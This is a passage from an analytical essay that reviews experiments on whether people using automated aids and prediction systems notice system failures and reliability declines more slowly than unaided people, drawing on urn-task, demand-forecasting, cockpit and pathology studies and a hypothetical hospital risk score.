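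More recent evidence again points towards under-use. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares a sample from West Point, the US Military Academy, with the general public, and reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time. Both did this more often than they accepted wrong advice. However, people can reject correct advice because they prefer their own answer, without ever having seen the AI err.

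### Rejecting an algorithm and diagnosing a failure

The model in the admissions experiment never failed. Its average error was about 23 percentiles in the practice forecasts and 22 in the paid ones, so anyone who dropped it because they thought something had gone wrong was mistaken. Of the people who had seen the model's forecasts, 76% rejected it, compared with 36% of those who had not.

On its own, this is not evidence that people are good at detecting failures, because a person who abandons every algorithm after its first few errors will also abandon the broken ones quickly. To test whether people can tell broken algorithms from working ones, an experimenter would need to add a group whose model really did break and compare how often each group abandoned its model. Dietvorst and colleagues had no such group because they were asking a different question.

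Most participants probably didn't think the model had broken. Those who watched it forecast learned that it was less accurate than they had hoped, which is different from learning that it had become less accurate. The control group guessed that 47% of the model's forecasts fell within 5 percentiles of the truth. People who had watched it guessed 28%, and the true figure, judging by the payments, was about 18%, so watching the model made their beliefs more accurate. Those who saw both sets of forecasts rated the model as slightly more likely than themselves to come that close (37% against 32%), but only 23% of them chose it.

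Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* reports another explanation from Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti, who suggest that people are willing to gamble on exceptional accuracy. Human forecasts vary more than an algorithm's, so they have a better chance of being almost exactly right but also a higher chance of being far off. Someone who thinks this way might abandon an algorithm even if they believe nothing is wrong with it.

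A failure would also have been hard to spot in the admissions task. In 15 practice forecasts, the working model came within 5 percentiles of the actual result fewer than three times on average. If a failed assumption had halved that rate, the model would have come that close once or twice. Even people suspicious of algorithms could not have reliably told the difference from so few forecasts.

Being quick to reject a system can even make people slower to notice when it later fails. A nurse in the invented hospital might give up on the risk score in its first month, after a run of flagged patients stayed well. When the laboratory changed its troponin test two years later, this nurse would be among the last to realise that the score had drifted, because they would no longer be comparing it with anything. If they had complained about the score from the start, the people who maintain it may also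 give little weight to their later complaints.

### Which failures people can react to

All the experiments that found a reaction to errors made those errors easy to see. Participants learned the true result within moments, on tasks where right and wrong were clear. In the life-support simulation, a warning light stayed red after a wrong repair. Even so, in the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, up to half of the students who used the aid followed its first wrong diagnosis, although they had access to readings that contradicted it.

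The case that people react quickly is fairly convincing when failures are sudden and visible. A system that starts giving absurd answers on a task its users understand will probably lose their trust within a few cases, and they may resist it, as child-welfare staff did with risk scores that were wrong. Trust also falls more when the bad advice affects the outcome. Yang and colleagues found that it fell by 5.0 points when people gave up a right answer to follow wrong advice, but by 3.7 when they kept their right answer. People who regularly catch a system's errors in time may therefore be slower to turn against it.

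The experiments leave open what happens when outcomes arrive late or never, when users cannot judge the answer themselves, and when accuracy declines gradually. The invented hospital has several of these problems at once. The only sign of the new troponin test there is ten more patients in every 100 who are flagged and stay well, and a nurse has no particular reason to remember them.

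## The case that unaided people notice change no sooner

A nurse who works without a risk score has no particular reason to remember those ten patients either. The third view starts from this point and denies that the system slows people down. If people without a system fall as far short of an ideal observer as its users do, taking the system away would not make anyone notice a change sooner.

Businesses have missed real changes and acted on expected ones that never came. Managers at the bicycle maker Schwinn dismissed the mountain bike as a fad in the late 1970s, and the company lost its dominance of the American market. In the late 1980s, Xerox saw Japanese chipmakers moving to an X-ray-based manufacturing method and shifted significant resources to follow them, but the industry did not change as expected. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, mention both cases but put little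 weight on them. Instead, they built a laboratory task in which they could calculate the right answer at every step.

### The regime-shift task

A computer draws ten balls, one at a time, from one of two urns. The red urn contains mostly red balls and the blue urn mostly blue ones. The computer starts with the red urn, and before each draw there is a fixed chance, q, that it switches to the blue urn for all remaining draws. Participants see the balls but not the urn. After each ball, they estimate the probability that the computer has switched.

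A blue ball is evidence of change, and the evidence is stronger the more the urns differ. Massey and Wu measure this strength by diagnosticity, d, which is how many times more likely a blue ball is to come up in a draw from the blue urn than in one from the red urn. If 60% of the balls in each urn are the urn's own colour, d is 1.5, and if 90% are, d is 9. For a prediction system, q is how often a background assumption fails, and d is how clearly a single case reveals the failure.

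The ideal answer takes two steps. Let *p* be the probability, before the next draw, that the computer has already switched. It may also switch just before this draw, so the probability first rises to

$$p' = p + (1-p)\,q$$

Then the ball arrives. A blue ball multiplies the odds of a switch by d, and a red ball divides them by d:

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \frac{p'}{1-p'} \times d \;\;\text{(blue)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{p'}{1-p'} \div d \;\;\text{(red)}$$

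Suppose the first two balls are blue, with q = 0.1 and d = 9. Before the first ball, *p'* is 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9. The first blue ball turns these into even odds, or 50%. The chance of a new switch then raises the probability to 55%, and the second blue ball raises it to about 92%. If the third ball is red, the probability falls to about 58%.

With q = 0.01 and d = 1.5, the same two blue balls raise the probability of a change to only about 1.5% after the first and about 4% after the second. An answer of 50% would be far too high here, although it was far too low in the previous setting.

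### Reacting to the signal and neglecting the setting

Massey and Wu expected people to make roughly this mistake. Their hypothesis, system neglect, is that people respond mainly to the signals they see and too little to the system that produces them. If so, people should under-react to signs of change where change is common and signals are precise, and over-react where change is rare and signals are noisy. The prediction is relative, so it could hold even if people under-reacted everywhere, provided they did so most where change is common and signals are precise.

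In the first study, 40 people at the University of Chicago each worked through 18 sequences, under 12 combinations of q (from 2% to 20%) and d (1.5, 3 or 9). The typical participant had taken three university courses in mathematics or statistics. The values of q and d stayed on the screen, and participants earned more for more accurate answers. They made $11.62 on average, while an ideal observer would have made $14.23.

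After a blue ball, participants typically raised their estimate by about 8 percentage points when they should have raised it by 16. They under-reacted in 11 of the 12 settings, and did so most where change was most likely and the signals were clearest. Massey and Wu fitted a model to the answers and found that participants distinguished between the settings, but much less than they should have. Participants behaved as if a 2% chance of a switch were about 3.4% and a 20% chance were only 10%. They treated a d of 1.5 as about 2, and a d of 9 as between 5 and 6.

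Random error could produce some of this, because a person whose ideal answer is close to 100% can only err downwards. In a second study, with 32 students, Massey and Wu therefore chose sequences whose ideal final answer was about the same (near 40%, 50% or 60%) in every setting. The pattern remained, and 29 of the 32 students showed it in most comparisons between settings.

In a third study, fifty students predicted the colour of the next ball instead of estimating probabilities, and immediately learned whether they were right. They were right 64% of the time, against 69% for an ideal observer, and changed their prediction 42% more often than they should have. They first predicted blue when the true probability of a switch averaged only 11% in the most stable and noisy setting, but waited until it was 90% in the most unstable and precise setting.

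An ideal observer would predict blue once the probability passed 50%, but these two figures somewhat exaggerate the gap. In the precise setting, a single blue ball on the first draw raises the probability that the next ball will come from the blue urn to about 75%, so even an ideal observer would not switch at exactly 50%. In the noisy setting, four balls in ten are blue even if nothing has changed, and some students may have been guessing that a blue one was due.

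The studies also disagree about whether people react too little or too much overall, since people mostly under-reacted when they gave probabilities and mostly over-reacted when they predicted colours. Massey and Wu suggest that people who give a probability stay too close to their previous answer, while people who choose between two colours can only make a large jump or none. The colour task is perhaps the closer model for staff on a ward, who have to decide whether to report a problem.

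### Twenty rounds of practice

Participants in the first study faced a new setting in every sequence, so they had little chance to get used to any one setting. Li, Massey and Wu (2013), in *Learning to Detect Change*, assigned each of 240 people to one of 12 settings for all 20 of their sequences of ten balls. After each sequence, participants learned which urn every ball had come from.

Participants earned $11.05 on average, 14.6% less than an ideal observer. Practice helped only a little, raising earnings from 84.2% of the ideal amount in the first four sequences to 86.6% in the last four. Earnings tended to rise over the session for 139 of the 240 participants, but system neglect was still present at the end.

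The improvement came mostly where signals were precise, or where they were moderately precise and change was common. In some noisy settings people hardly learned. Li and colleagues found that learning was weaker where a first blue ball was often followed immediately by a red one, which seemed to contradict the sign of change. This inconsistency accounted for 40% of the difference in learning between settings. But there were only 12 settings to compare, and the experimenters did not vary the inconsistency separately from q and d.

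Experienced staff probably have less opportunity to learn to notice changes than these participants had. A nurse may live through only a few changes of laboratory test in a career, and nobody tells them afterwards when the old expectations stopped being right. Long experience of a ward is therefore weak evidence that someone is good at noticing when it changes.

### Forecasting demand without an algorithm

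Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen (2011), in *Demand Forecasting Behavior*, asked people to forecast demand from its history without an algorithm, a task closer to most people's work than judging urns. Temporary shocks, of typical size *n*, moved demand for a single period, while permanent shocks, of typical size *c*, shifted its level for good. A forecaster surprised by today's figure has to judge how much of the surprise will last.

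The best forecast moves from the old one by a fraction α* of the latest error, where

$$\alpha^* = \frac{2}{1+\sqrt{1+4/W}}, \qquad W = \frac{c^2}{n^2}$$

If there are no permanent shocks, W and α* are both 0. The forecaster should ignore each new error, because demand is only fluctuating around a fixed level. If permanent shocks are four times the size of temporary ones, W is 16 and α* is 0.94, so the forecaster should adjust the next forecast by nearly all of each error.

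*Replication Report for "Demand Forecasting Behavior"* (Katok and Hyndman, 2023) reports that two teams repeated these two conditions, with 135 students in Dallas and 139 in Michigan. The original study had 43 people in each condition. The weights people put on the latest error were as follows:

| Condition | Ideal | Original study | Dallas | Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No permanent shocks | 0 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
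| Large permanent shocks | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Suppose a forecaster predicts 500 units and demand turns out to be 520. The weights in the original study imply that people would raise their next forecast to about 508 in the stable condition, where it should stay at 500, and to 514 in the unstable one, where it should rise to 519. Kremer and colleagues found that these errors reduced accuracy more in stable conditions than in unstable ones.

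Massey and Wu told their participants how often change occurred and how reliable the signals were. Kremer and colleagues did not, as *An Evolutionary Analysis of Narrative Selection* (2025) notes, so their participants had to judge from the data how stable demand was, as real forecasters do. The pattern also extends beyond students with small sums at stake. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) reports that people make too much of weak evidence and too little of strong evidence in betting and financial markets as well as in an experiment.

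### Why people neglect the setting

In *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, Wang, Wu and Wu repeated the urn task with 30 people in a brain scanner. The chance of a switch was 1%, 5% or 10%, and d was again 1.5, 3 or 9. Participants behaved as if the 1% chance were 3.7% and the 10% chance 6.5%, so a tenfold difference shrank to less than twofold. They treated a d of 1.5 as about 2 and a d of 9 as 3.5.

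People who underweighted how often change occurred were not especially likely to underweight how reliable the signals were. The brain scans were consistent with this, as sensitivity to the signals' reliability was associated with activity in a network of frontal and parietal regions, and sensitivity to the frequency of change with activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. These may therefore be two separate weaknesses, and correcting one might not correct the other.

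A reviewer of the paper objected that other explanations fit the answers equally well. Participants may have pulled every value towards the average of the values they met in the experiment, shaded their answers towards 50%, or had trouble with numerical probabilities. Wang and colleagues reply that Massey and Wu found the same pattern when people only predicted colours, and when the ideal answer was the same in every setting. These findings count against the second and third explanations more than the first, since someone who mentally averages the settings would also make those mistakes. The learning study is better evidence against the first, because each person met only one setting and had no range of settings to average, yet the neglect persisted in a somewhat weaker form. People may still bring into the laboratory a general sense of how often things change.

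Whichever of these explanations is right, people without a prediction system judge change badly, even when they know the rules, see every signal and have nothing else to do.

### What the unaided baseline looks like on a ward

Most failures of background assumptions occur in stable, noisy settings. Laboratories, for example, seldom change their tests, and one patient's outcome is weak evidence of a change. In the invented hospital, 80% of patients with a score near 20% stayed well under the old test, and 90% do under the new one. Each patient who stays well multiplies the odds that the test has changed by only 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, and each patient who deteriorates halves them. If the chance of a lasting change is one in a thousand per patient, ten patients in a row who stay well raise the probability of a change to only about 2%. A nurse who had just seen ten such patients would probably put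 it much higher, whether the nurse's expectation of how many would deteriorate came from a score or from experience.

If system neglect carries over to the ward, unaided staff would tend to raise false alarms rather than miss changes. They would report a real failure fairly soon, but they would also report many that had not occurred. An experimenter who recorded only the detection delay might mistake this frequent reporting for vigilance.

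People who have a prediction system can neglect the setting in the same way. If a system's accuracy may have fallen to 80%, each error multiplies by 20 the odds that it has fallen when the system used to be right 99% of the time, but only doubles those odds when it used to be right 90% of the time. Users should therefore react more strongly to an error from a system that has been more accurate. But in the picture-memory experiment by Yang and colleagues, a wrong recommendation cut trust by about the same amount whether the aid was right 70% or 90% of the time. This suggests that people with and without an aid share the same weakness, although trust is not the same as a judgment that something has changed.

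### How a system could help or hurt

A prediction system's records could make up for some of this weakness, because people can count the errors in them. If a hospital has stored risk scores near 20% for 200 patients, it can check how many deteriorated. If the scores were accurate, about 40 should have. If only 20 did, chance is a poor explanation, because it would produce a count that low less than one time in a thousand.

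People can still draw the wrong conclusions when they are able to count errors. This happened to the people watching balls on a screen, which were easy to count, and to the demand forecasters, who could compare every forecast with the result. The advantage comes from applying a statistical rule to the errors, either by hand or with software such as automatic drift alarms.

Whether people notice a change also depends on the type of system. *Physics-Informed Fractional Load Forecasting With Memory-Aware Break Detection for Reserve Scheduling* (2026) describes a way to detect sudden shifts in electricity demand, like the one in March 2020, by accumulating a forecast's daily errors. If the forecast always returns to a fixed average, it stays wrong after such a shift, and the evidence keeps building up. But a forecast that gives weight to a long history of recent demand gradually adjusts and recovers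 some accuracy by itself, so its errors show the shift less and less. Anyone who looks only at the latest errors may then never learn that demand has changed.

On the other hand, people who use a system could lose the habit of watching for errors. If everyone weighs evidence so badly that they need twice as many checked cases as an ideal observer, they would need about 134 instead of 67 to notice a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80%. People who check every case would then notice after about 134 cases, while people who check only a tenth of a system's predictions would notice after about 1,340. Bad judgment doubles the delay for both groups, so the prediction checkers still take ten times as long.

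### Why the answer should vary between settings

Whether people with a system notice change later than people without one may depend on the setting, because unaided people respond too slowly in some settings and too readily in others. They respond too slowly where signals are precise and change is common, and even a simple count of a system's errors could outperform them there. They respond too readily where signals are noisy and change is rare, so a system that made them more cautious might delay detection but still improve their judgment.

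The two groups may also see different evidence of the same failure. Suppose that under the old troponin test, 80 in 100 patients with a positive result had a damaged heart, and that under the new test only 40 do. A doctor who follows up each positive result then meets a healthy heart in 60% of cases instead of 20%. The average weight of evidence per case, D, is

$$D = 0.6\,\ln\frac{0.6}{0.2} + 0.4\,\ln\frac{0.4}{0.8} \approx 0.38$$

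The figure was about 0.037 for someone who watches only how patients with a score near 20% fare. The doctor therefore needs roughly a tenth as many cases to notice the change. The score combines troponin with age, pulse and other inputs, which makes a change in any one of them harder to detect. A doctor who has the score can still look at the troponin results directly, so having the score delays noticing only if it stops people from looking at those results.

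The system could have an advantage when change is gradual. If the hospital's patients slowly become older and frailer, no single case looks odd, and a doctor's expectations may shift along with the patients. The stored scores don't shift, so comparing them with outcomes two years later could reveal a change that nobody on the ward had noticed.

Massey and Wu suggest that people with a personal stake in the old state of affairs may be slower to accept that it has ended. A consultant who has taught a rule of thumb for twenty years may defend it longer than a nurse would defend a score that the hospital bought. But a manager who championed the purchase could defend the score longer than the consultant defends the rule.

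### Why poor unaided detection does not settle the matter

Every participant in these experiments worked unaided. The results therefore show that people without a system detect change badly, but not whether using one would make them even worse at it.

The experiments also leave out attention, which is the main concern in the argument that reliance slows people down. In the urn task, participants had to look at every ball and respond to it before the next one appeared, so their attention had no chance to lapse. The results therefore show how people weigh evidence once they have it, but users of a prediction system may still gather less of it.

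In another respect, the laboratory task was easier than real work. Massey and Wu's participants knew that a change might come, what it would look like and how likely it was. Nurses are not told this about a new laboratory test, with or without a score, so unaided detection may be worse at work than in the experiment. If so, a system could do less harm, but unaided staff do notice some changes, and a system could make them miss those. Only an experiment with an unaided control group can measure that effect.

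## Whether people with an automated aid miss what people without one catch

Few experiments have compared people who have an automated aid with an unaided control group. Most of these come from aviation psychology, where the aid is a warning system or an autopilot and does not make forecasts.

### Missed events in a simulated cockpit

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known comparison in 1999. Skitka describes the experiment in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. Their main job was to use a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever gauges entered the red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, which happened 100 times in all.

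Half of the students had an automated monitoring aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned them that the aid could make mistakes, whereas the gauges and the map were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the events and gave a wrong instruction on six other occasions.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%. Students without it missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. Those with the aid also followed 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, or 65%, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six. (One passage in the NASA report puts the aided students' accuracy on the unannounced events at 65%, but their total score adds up only if they missed 2.44.)

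The scoring slightly inflates the unaided students' results. On the six unannounced events, any button press counted as noticing, even of the wrong button. On the 88 events that the aid announced correctly, only correct responses counted, and the unaided students got 72 right while the aided students got 83. But the lenient scoring applied to both groups, so it is very unlikely to explain a gap of 41% to 3%.

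Over all 100 events, students with the aid did modestly better, with 88.7 right responses against 83.7. The aid gained them about 11 right responses and cost them about six. This balance depends on how often the aid fails. Each correct announcement raised the chance of a right response by about 13 percentage points, and each failure lowered it by about 51, averaged over missing announcements and wrong instructions. If the aid fails on a share *f* of events, and people go on using it in the same way, gains and losses cancel when

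$$0.127\,(1-f) = 0.515\,f, \qquad f \approx 0.20$$

The aid in the experiment failed on 12 events in 100. At 20 in 100, the students would have done equally well with or without it, and above 20 they would have done better without it. A failed assumption could therefore make a useful aid harmful even if the aid were still right most of the time.

The aid did not improve the students' steering or make the work feel easier. This counts slightly against the attentional model, since one would expect people who stop watching the gauges to have more attention for steering and do it better.

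Working with a partner did not help either. In a second experiment, all 144 students had the aid, and some worked in pairs in which the second person also had arithmetic problems to do. Both pairs and students working alone missed about 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed about 3.25 of six wrong instructions.

These results are good evidence that people with an aid check less, which is the second step of the argument that reliance slows people down in noticing failures. The experiment did not measure how long people take to notice a lasting change, because there was none to notice. The aid's failures were scattered through the session, and it was no less reliable at the end than at the start. Someone who is not looking at the gauges will presumably also miss a pattern in them, but the experiment did not test this.

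### Twenty minutes and a second task

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, give some idea of when people stop checking. In their two experiments, forty people used a flight simulation in four half-hour sessions, steering and managing the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions. The share of malfunctions the routine caught stayed either high or low for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

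After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching the malfunctions it missed. When people had no task but monitoring, they caught malfunctions very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the automation's reliability was constant.

This study compares two kinds of automation, so it cannot show whether people without any would have done better. But it suggests when to expect a gap like the one Skitka found. Her students worked for more than an hour in total, with a joystick task that needed constant attention. A shorter experiment, or one with no other task, might have found little difference between the groups.

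### Noticing that the controls have changed

Kessel and Wickens (1982), in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, came closer to the question of failed assumptions by testing whether people noticed occasional changes in how a cursor responded to its controls. The 18 participants either steered the cursor by hand or watched an autopilot steer it. Those who steered noticed the changes faster and more accurately than those who watched.

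*The Internal Model*, an earlier conference paper by Kessel and Wickens, describes the set-up. The cursor had to follow a target around a screen. At first, the stick largely controlled the cursor's speed. After a change, it mostly controlled the cursor's acceleration, so the cursor became sluggish and whoever was steering had to anticipate. The computer made a change only when the cursor was close to the target, because otherwise the cursor would sometimes have jumped and revealed the change. The controls changed about five times in each two-and-a-half-minute trial, and participants pulled a trigger when they thought a change had happened.

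A student who overlooked a gauge in Skitka's experiment missed something plainly visible on the screen. In the steering task, the relation between the stick and the cursor changed, but no single cursor position was wrong. People could detect the change only by comparing a series of movements with what they expected. A nurse has to do the same with a series of scores when a new treatment changes the relation between a patient's pulse and their risk. Kessel and Wickens also used a measure of accuracy that accounts for false alarms, so the people who steered did not score higher merely because they pulled the trigger more often.

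The experiment is only partly comparable to relying on automated predictions. Participants had practised with the controls in both states and knew that changes would come. If they missed one, the controls returned to normal after about six seconds, so the experiment could not record a long delay. People steering by hand also got information from the feel of the stick and could move it to test a suspicion. A doctor who estimates risks unaided has no comparable physical feedback, so doing the task oneself may help less with predictions.

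People who had steered for three days before they watched the autopilot noticed more than those who had not. Three days of watching gave people no lasting advantage when they went on to steer. Each group had only six people, but the result supports Bainbridge's worry about later generations of operators who have never run the plant by hand.

### Experiments that point the other way

In other comparisons, people who did the work themselves were no better at noticing failures than people with an automated aid, or were worse. Ephrath and Curry (1977), in *Detection by pilots of system failures during instrument landings*, simulated landings in poor visibility. Pilots noticed a failure significantly faster when the autopilot controlled the affected axis, such as pitch, than when they controlled it by hand.

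Workload is probably not the whole explanation, although flying by hand does take attention that a pilot could otherwise give to the instruments. Micalizzi and Wickens (1980), in *The Application of Additive Factors Methodology to Workload Assessment*, conclude that active control helps detection "when other factors are held roughly equivalent", which they seldom are outside a laboratory. But Ephrath and Curry separated the effect of workload from the effect of who was in control, and found that control mattered more.

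In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) also included an unaided condition to test whether people would be less alert and detect less with computer help than without it. According to the FAA's *Office of Aerospace Medicine Technical Reports*, the results did not support that hypothesis.

The most recent comparison, *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight* (van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues, 2025), used gradual faults. It put 20 licensed pilots in a moving simulator. In one scenario an engine slowly lost power, and in another ice built up and the aircraft began to pitch upwards. Each pilot met both faults twice, once flying by hand and once on autopilot. The researchers said they were testing the simulator's realism, so the pilots did not know the study was about detection, but they had been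 told to call out anything odd.

Pilots took about 20 seconds to notice the engine failure, whether they flew by hand or on autopilot. They noticed the ice after 70 seconds by hand and 78 seconds on autopilot, a difference just short of statistical significance. But eight of the 20 pilots on autopilot noticed the ice only when the aircraft began to stall, compared with two of the 20 who flew by hand.

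A gauge showed the engine losing power, and with the autopilot on, 13 pilots first noticed the problem there, perhaps because they had attention to spare for the gauges. No instrument showed the ice, but the autopilot moved the control column to compensate for it, and pilots who kept their hands on the column noticed the problem 23 seconds sooner on average than those who did not.

This may be why the older experiments disagree. Automation seems to help people notice a failure when the sign of it appears somewhere they look when they have time, and to hinder them when only someone doing the task would see it. By analogy, a nurse who saves an hour a day by using a risk score might be more likely to read the laboratory's notice about its new troponin test, but less likely to realise that patients with a positive test no longer look as ill as they used to.

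### Recent measurements with AI

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which reviews research on general-purpose AI, evidence of automation bias in work with generative AI has accumulated. The size of the bias and how long it lasts appear to vary with the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for their decisions. The report's main example is *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), an experiment in which people checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. In two other recent experiments with specialists, *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) studied pathologists, and *What is Human in Judgment?* compared West Point cadets with the public.

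| Experiment | Participants and task | Unaided comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues | 2,784 online workers in the US checked ten suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions | None |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images | The same people and images, without AI, two weeks earlier |
| *What is Human in Judgment?* | 236 cadets and 702 young people with a university education classified aircraft as friendly or hostile in ten rounds | Each person's answer before the advice, but no chance to reconsider without advice |

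All three experiments counted errors on single outputs. None measured whether people noticed a lasting change.

Beck and colleagues wrote the suggestions themselves, so they could control which were wrong. Half of their participants had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. This extra effort made people less likely to correct errors, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes. But they also rejected fewer suggestions that were right, so the effort made them more reluctant to disagree with the AI without making them less accurate overall (68% against 66%). Participants with favourable attitudes to AI did worse, mainly because they accepted more wrong suggestions.

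One part of this design comes close to testing a change in reliability. The first three suggestions were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half. Everyone then saw the same seven tables, with four wrong suggestions and three correct ones. The AI's accuracy therefore fell from three out of three to three out of seven for the first group, and rose from zero to the same level for the second. The two groups did about equally well on the seven tables, so the AI's early accuracy did not noticeably change how alert people were.

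In the life-support simulation, by contrast, an early error made students check more. Those students could see when a repair had failed, but Beck and colleagues' participants apparently did not learn whether their answers were right, so a wrong suggestion could make them warier of the AI only if they noticed the error. Three tables may also be too few to form an impression of the AI.

Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it correctly placed the share of tumour cells above or below 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. In 38 of 560 estimates made with AI, or 7%, an expert who had been right without the AI was wrong after seeing its wrong estimate. In 29 cases, a correct AI estimate led an expert to correct a mistake. On this measure, the AI's influence did slightly more harm than good. However, the experts' average error was smaller with the AI, at about 12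 percentage points instead of 14.

The 7% is hard to interpret as a rate of automation bias. It is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right, so the share among wrong AI estimates must be higher. But an expert who estimates 24% for an image one week may estimate 27% two weeks later without any AI. The experts did not make a second estimate alone, so it is unclear how many of the 38 changes the AI caused. Time pressure did not make such reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. Rosbach and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of medical decision aids in which wrong advice made a wrong clinical judgment 26% more likely.

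In the easier rounds of the aircraft experiment with AI advice, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of rounds and the public in 9.0%. Among only the rounds in which the advice was wrong, the estimated rates are about 8% and 18%. The cadets were also better at the task. They classified 77% of aircraft correctly in practice rounds, while the public classified 52% correctly, hardly better than guessing. A person who cannot tell the aircraft apart has little reason to reject advice. The difference in following wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the public had also taken part three years earlier, when people had less experience of AI.

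These experiments were mostly short, and none gave people a competing task. Participants spent around nine minutes on Beck and colleagues' ten tables, and the cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete their whole survey. If Parasuraman and colleagues are right that complacency takes about 20 minutes to develop and requires people to have other work, these participants would have shown little of it. Their errors probably had another cause, such as the difficulty of checking an answer that looks plausible.

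### How automation bias and slow detection interact

Automation bias concerns how someone treats a single output, but it can also keep them from noticing that an assumption has failed. Noticing this requires seeing a pattern across many outputs, and when a person accepts an error, they take it for a success and don't count it as evidence against the system.

In the earlier example, where accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, an ideal observer needs 67 checked cases to detect the drop if people catch every error, and 145 if they accept half of the errors. Skitka's students followed wrong instructions 65% of the time. If people accept errors at that rate, the observer needs about 210 cases, and a system that is 80% accurate looks 93% accurate to the people checking it.

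The effect is worse if the failure produces errors that are harder to catch. Beck and colleagues' participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but just 31% of errors they could recognise only by understanding the rules for counting emissions. Suppose a system makes 10 errors in every 100 outputs, all of the easier kind, and after an assumption fails it makes 20, all of the harder kind. At those rates, its users catch about eight errors in every 100 outputs before the failure and six after it. Users who judge the system by how many errors they catch would think it had improved, even though its error rate had doubled.

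People who accept an aid's errors can count them as successes and so overestimate the aid. Outcome feedback can prevent this by revealing the errors. Skitka's results suggest that even without feedback this does not always happen, because the students in her study underestimated the aid. It announced 94% of events, but they thought it had announced 81%, and they underestimated the accuracy of its instructions by a similar amount. The experimenters' warning may have influenced these estimates. Students who thought that more of the instructions had been wrong followed fewer wrong ones. Catching errors may have taught them that the aid was unreliable, but it is equally possible that those who distrusted the aid checked it more.

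The same students show that people can have automation bias without being slow to notice a problem. They knew the aid was unreliable, and thought it less reliable than it was, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions. Those who felt the aid let them hand over responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

People without automation bias can also be slow to notice that a system has become less accurate. If someone often rejects right answers, their disagreements with the system reveal little about its accuracy, because they are mostly the person's own mistakes. Suppose a doctor catches 80% of a system's errors but also rejects 30% of its right answers. If the system's accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, the doctor's rejection rate rises only from 35% to 40%. Even an ideal observer would need about 560 cases to detect the change from those rejections, more than twice as many as for the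 users who accept 65% of the errors. A sceptical user may therefore make fewer commission errors than a trusting one and still take longer to realise that the system has got worse.

People who correct each error as it arises can also miss the pattern. Two of the pilots who flew the icing scenario by hand noticed the problem only when the aircraft began to stall. Van den Eijkel and colleagues think these pilots had been countering the upward pitch all along, pushing the nose down or adjusting the trim without realising it.

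## Whether a good record delays noticing a fall in reliability

One argument is that reliance makes people slower to notice when an aid becomes less reliable, because its good record leads them to put new errors down to chance. If so, people should take longer to notice a decline in an aid that used to be right 90% of the time than in one that used to be right 75% of the time. The experiments with cockpit gauges and company figures could not test this properly, because they scattered the aid's errors through the session or lasted only a few minutes. Other experimenters have made an aid less reliable without announcing it, and recorded when people reported the change, how reliable they judged the aid to be, or how much they trusted it.

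### Silent degradation in an inspection task

Silent degradation is a fall in an automated aid's reliability that happens without an alert. In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which 60 people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid. Each person completed 12 scenarios. Each scenario began with 60 training trials, or 100 if the person needed more, in which the aid was right either 75% or 90% of the time. In the next 100 trials, its reliability either stayed the same or was 5 or 10 percentage points lower. The aid's errors were false alarms in half of the scenarios and missed scratches in the other half. Participants checked each output and pressed a "Failure" button when they first judged that there had been a lasting drop in the aid's reliability.

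Tan and colleagues calculated how far reliability had to fall before a typical participant had a 50% chance of having pressed the button. By trial 100, this threshold was 2.5 points for the aid that started at 75% and 4.6 points for the one that started at 90%. The good record appears to have nearly doubled the loss that people needed to see.

The gap between the two thresholds appeared only late in the scenarios. At 20, 40 and 60 trials, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The thresholds at 20 trials (18 and 16 points) are also extrapolations, because the aid's reliability never fell by more than 10 points.

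A low threshold can mean that people are good at detecting small losses, but it can also mean that they press the button readily whether or not anything has changed. The curves that Tan and colleagues fitted to the data make it possible to tell these apart. For a loss of *L* points, the chance that a typical participant has reported a failure is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+bL)}}$$

Here *a* sets how often people report a failure that has not happened, and *b* sets how steeply reports rise as the loss grows. At trial 100, *a* is −0.788 and *b* is 0.312 for the aid that started at 75%. For the aid that started at 90%, they are −2.359 and 0.514. The curves give these chances of a report:

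| Loss of reliability | By trial 40, from 75% | By trial 40, from 90% | By trial 100, from 75% | By trial 100, from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 21% | 13% | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 49% | 53% | 91% | 94% |

People were more reluctant to report a failure when the aid had a good record, but they were also better at telling a real loss of reliability from no loss. With the aid that started at 90% reliability, a 10-point loss raised the chance of a report by 86 percentage points, from 9% to 94%. With the other aid, the same loss raised it by 60 points.

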